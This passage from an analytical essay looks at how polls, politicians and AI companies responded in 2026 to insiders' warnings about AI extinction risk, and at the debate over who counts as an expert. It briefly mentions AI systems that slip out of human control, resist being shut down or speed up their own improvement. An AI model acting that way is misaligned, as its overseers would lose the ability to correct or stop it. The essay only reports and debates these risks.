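The warnings could have drawn more attention to AI without making anyone think it more dangerous. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), published on 8 October, found that 44 percent of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote, compared with 84 percent for the economy. AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues, just behind gun policy and ahead of the size of the federal government.

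Pew's 44 percent doesn't show an increase from Gallup's figure of less than half a percent, because the two polls asked different questions. Gallup asked people to name the country's main problem. Pew asked how important particular issues were, and people will agree that many issues are very important when a pollster reads them out. In the same Pew survey, 41 percent called environment and climate policy very important, yet only 1 percent named the environment as the country's main problem in Gallup's July poll. An issue can therefore score about 40 percent on Pew's question and almost nothing on Gallup's even without a famous resignation.

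Pew's result shows at least that a month of headlines about extinction had not made AI a leading election issue. Jain had argued in June that the danger would stay theoretical for voters until they saw its effects in their own lives, and a colleague worried that only a crisis would change this. Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the warnings seem to have been such a crisis for most voters.

The polls also show that many people shared Coxon and Hubinger's worry about AI slipping out of human control, but were more concerned about other dangers. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News poll published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents doing harm by themselves. In the ABC poll, respondents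 were much more likely to see a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 percent) or eliminating many jobs (65 percent) than of extinction.

The fear of hacking might come from the Hugging Face attack, which people had read about. It could also be older. Most people had formed their worries about AI at least a year before Coxon wrote anything. In August 2025, 77 percent of Americans feared that AI could be used to stir up political chaos and 71 percent that it would permanently put too many people out of work, according to The Daily Star's *US adults fear AI could steal jobs, Reuters poll shows*.

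The public was closer to the experts on remedies. Fifty-five percent told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13 percent said it would be bad. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing because AI was already good enough and continuing for the sake of its benefits, 48 percent wanted a pause and 31 percent wanted to continue. CBS found that people wanted to slow development but not stop it.

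Again, much of this support came before the warnings. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress published a survey in which 68 percent of likely voters backed a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The firm must have done most or all of its interviews before the post. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64 percent held that view in a late-September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The Economist/YouGov figure in May was 71 percent. Because the two pollsters used different methods, these figures are not evidence of a fall, and certainly not of a rise.

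There were some signs of a partisan divide. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) emphasises agreement, citing the 17 percent of both Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's voters who thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. In the next category down, "significant" risk, the shares were 17 percent of Trump's voters and 26 percent of Harris's.

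Opinion had not yet split the way Grace imagined in her account of people inside and outside the smoky room. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of President Trump, both wanted federal action. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either party. An expert who warned about AI in September 2026 could still reach both sides, although Trump was making that harder by calling such warnings a hoax.

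### What politicians and companies did

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* the week before Coxon resigned, so the warnings did not prompt it. The act would outlaw AI systems that could surpass human thinking and resist being shut down, and would halt advanced development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. Coxon and Hubinger did give Sanders an argument for it. On 9 September he wrote that "the very people building this technology" admitted it could threaten humanity's future.

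A congressional candidate in Michigan provides better evidence of influence. William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate campaign group the Sunrise Movement, had won the Democratic nomination in August partly by addressing voters' fears about data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. In a video posted two days after Coxon's resignation, Lawrence said that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", a phrase Coxon had used. He then called for a pause on developing AI models and building data centres.

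Coxon had not asked for a pause on data centres in the post, but Lawrence attached the warning to a campaign that was already winning votes. This was good politics, because 61 percent of voters in Pew's survey disliked leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and only 8 percent liked them. Big Technology had predicted that researchers' warnings might lead to data centre pauses. Fewer data centres might slow AI down, but a town can also refuse one because of noise and electricity bills, and the company can build it elsewhere.

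The company leaders' calls for a slowdown are the outcome most closely tied to the warnings. The Blaze writes that the warnings prompted Amodei's post, and the timing fits, since a chief executive has to respond when his staff have just said in public that there is no plan. Amodei might have reached the same position anyway. In July, more than 1,100 people in the industry had asked for help with pacing, and the Hugging Face attack had embarrassed OpenAI. The warnings may only have brought the announcement forward, but they probably also made it easier for the other leaders to agree, since none of them wanted to look less careful than Amodei that week.

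According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, claiming that the leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement between competitors. There is little doubt that the leaders' statements prompted the suit, because the suit is about them. If the courts take it seriously, executives who want to slow down will have a reason to stop saying so, much as Italian seismologists learned from the L'Aquila trial that speaking in public could be dangerous.

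Trump met several technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Without the public calls for a slowdown, he would have had less reason to meet them, though the Hugging Face attack might have been enough. Trump backed rapid development, and the promise of self-policing let him respond to the alarm without regulating anybody. But most of the public wanted more than that. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

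Congress could not have acted quickly, because the House of Representatives was in recess until November. In September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed a law requiring leading companies to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside them. The government could block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

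The waiting period targets AI that speeds up its own improvement, which was Hubinger's main worry. Casar's priorities had moved in the same direction by then. According to the magazine *Reason*, he wanted the next Congress to take up a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had already singled out automated AI development in July, so it is at least as likely as the September warnings to have caused this shift in framing. The companies' own research plans may be a likelier cause than either.

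None of these proposals had become law by early December. So far, the warnings have changed what the leaders of AI companies say in public and given politicians new talking points. They may also have contributed to a White House agreement that leaves the companies to regulate themselves.

### Marketing, capture and sincerity

Some prominent people rejected the warnings altogether, including Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, so it would lose customers in a slowdown. Others doubted the companies' motives. They suspected that talk of extinction was marketing, because it made the products sound powerful, or that the companies wanted regulations that they could afford and smaller rivals could not. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

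Politico polled people about the first suspicion. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, and 26 percent thought they were trying to make their products look more powerful or important. That is surprisingly generous, given that three-quarters of Americans say they don't trust these leaders. Respondents may have reasoned as the public did about Paul Berg and the other biologists of 1974, whom people believed partly because they were warning against work they wanted to do.

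Big Technology argues that the warnings make no sense as marketing. OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to sell shares to the public and needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. The warnings encouraged politicians to call for hearings and pauses, which threatened that growth. The argument is convincing for Coxon, who left the industry and suggested a temporary ban, and for Hubinger, who was unlikely to help sales by announcing that his employer has no plan.

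That argument is less convincing about the chief executives, because a company can lose from a pause and still gain from a particular rule. Anthropic could afford outside evaluators more easily than a start-up could. A wait of 60 to 90 days would hurt every leading company, but it might hurt the one in front less than a general pause would. Sacks's charge can't be dismissed just because the warnings are sincere, since people can believe in a danger and still prefer the remedy that suits them. It is more useful to ask whether someone with no stake in Anthropic would recommend the same rules.

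Big Technology's other complaint is that nobody can calculate the risk of extinction, and that a percentage makes a guess look like mathematics. Hubinger presented the figure as a personal view, and he has no record of past extinctions from which to calculate a rate, as seismologists have for earthquakes. But listeners can infer from "more than 10 percent", and not from "possible", that the person responsible for testing a company's safety methods would not be astonished if they failed. People should treat the figure as evidence of how worried he is.

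### Who counts as an expert

Ball objects more fundamentally that arguing over whether the right figure is 10 percent or 1 percent accepts the industry's framing. In his view, AI companies have spent years cultivating the idea that their engineers are geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand, so journalists assume that the people who make AI know best what it will do. When Hinton endorsed Hubinger's figure on *Newsnight*, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

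The linguist Emily Bender made a similar complaint to him about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She thinks journalists believe people in the industry too readily, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and either ignore critics or bring them on as token sceptics. She wants the coverage to include many other kinds of expertise. Ball and Bender share the older worry that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but their point about expertise does not depend on that worry.

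They are partly right. Coxon learned from his job how fast models were improving and what his colleagues were afraid of, but not whether governments can agree to stop a race, how companies respond to regulation or how societies have coped with other dangerous technologies. A political scientist or a historian may know more about those questions, but few people seem to have asked one.

The objection is weaker against what Coxon and Hubinger reported as insiders. An outsider can't say whether a company has a plan for controlling a system it hasn't built yet, or what its senior researchers admit in private. Insiders are the best available witnesses on these points, and British shoppers would have been better off in 1990 if someone inside the agriculture ministry had spoken as freely. It also seems unfair to call the message an industry product when one of the messengers was saying that the industry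 was behaving irresponsibly.

But the insiders may not be typical of people who work on AI. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted papers on AI and related subjects, and analysed 4,260 replies for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). In answer to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 3 percent named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at nearly 11 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

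These researchers were also more optimistic about AI than the public. Nine percent thought its risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent in a survey of British adults. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that a few powerful voices have distorted people's picture of what researchers in the field think.

The 3 percent figure covers only existential risk, one of 51 categories into which the analysts sorted the answers, and several other categories concern closely related fears. Four percent of respondents named alignment and control, meaning the problem of making AI do what people want. Two percent named very advanced AI, 1.6 percent general worries about safety, and 1 percent the loss of human control over events. Adding these to existential risk gives up to 12 percent, or somewhat less if some answers fell into two categories. That would be about as many as named malicious use.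 It is still a small minority, but no single worry was named by a large share of respondents.

The question also measures which risk researchers worry about most, not how likely they think each one is. A researcher who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of extinction might well name misinformation as her biggest worry, because she sees it every day. Similarly, 27 percent of American voters in June thought extinction likely, but hardly any of them put AI among their top issues. So the new survey doesn't contradict the one by Grace and colleagues, in which the median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at about 5 percent.

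O'Donovan and colleagues object that the earlier survey treated researchers as people with privileged access to the future, and that an organisation with an interest in existential risk ran it. They are not neutral either. One of them, Jack Stilgoe, warns in Ball's article against building regulations "around a future fantasy". Each team asked questions that suited its view of what matters, and both got honest answers.

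Most of the people invited to take each survey did not reply. Only 7.6 percent replied to O'Donovan and colleagues, and they may hold stronger or otherwise different opinions from those who didn't. More than three-quarters of those who replied worked in universities or research organisations. Very few can have worked on the models Coxon was describing, which were the most advanced ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. If a small group has information that the rest of the field lacks, it may be right even though its views are unrepresentative. Its members may also have persuaded one another to share a fear, since people who believe in the danger are more likely to take jobs preventing it.

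Opinion in the field may also have changed since 2024. That November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Some may have wanted a slowdown to protect jobs or give regulators time, not because they expected extinction. A journalist looking for a typical AI researcher to set against Coxon could therefore easily have found one who disagreed with him about extinction but agreed that the companies should slow down.
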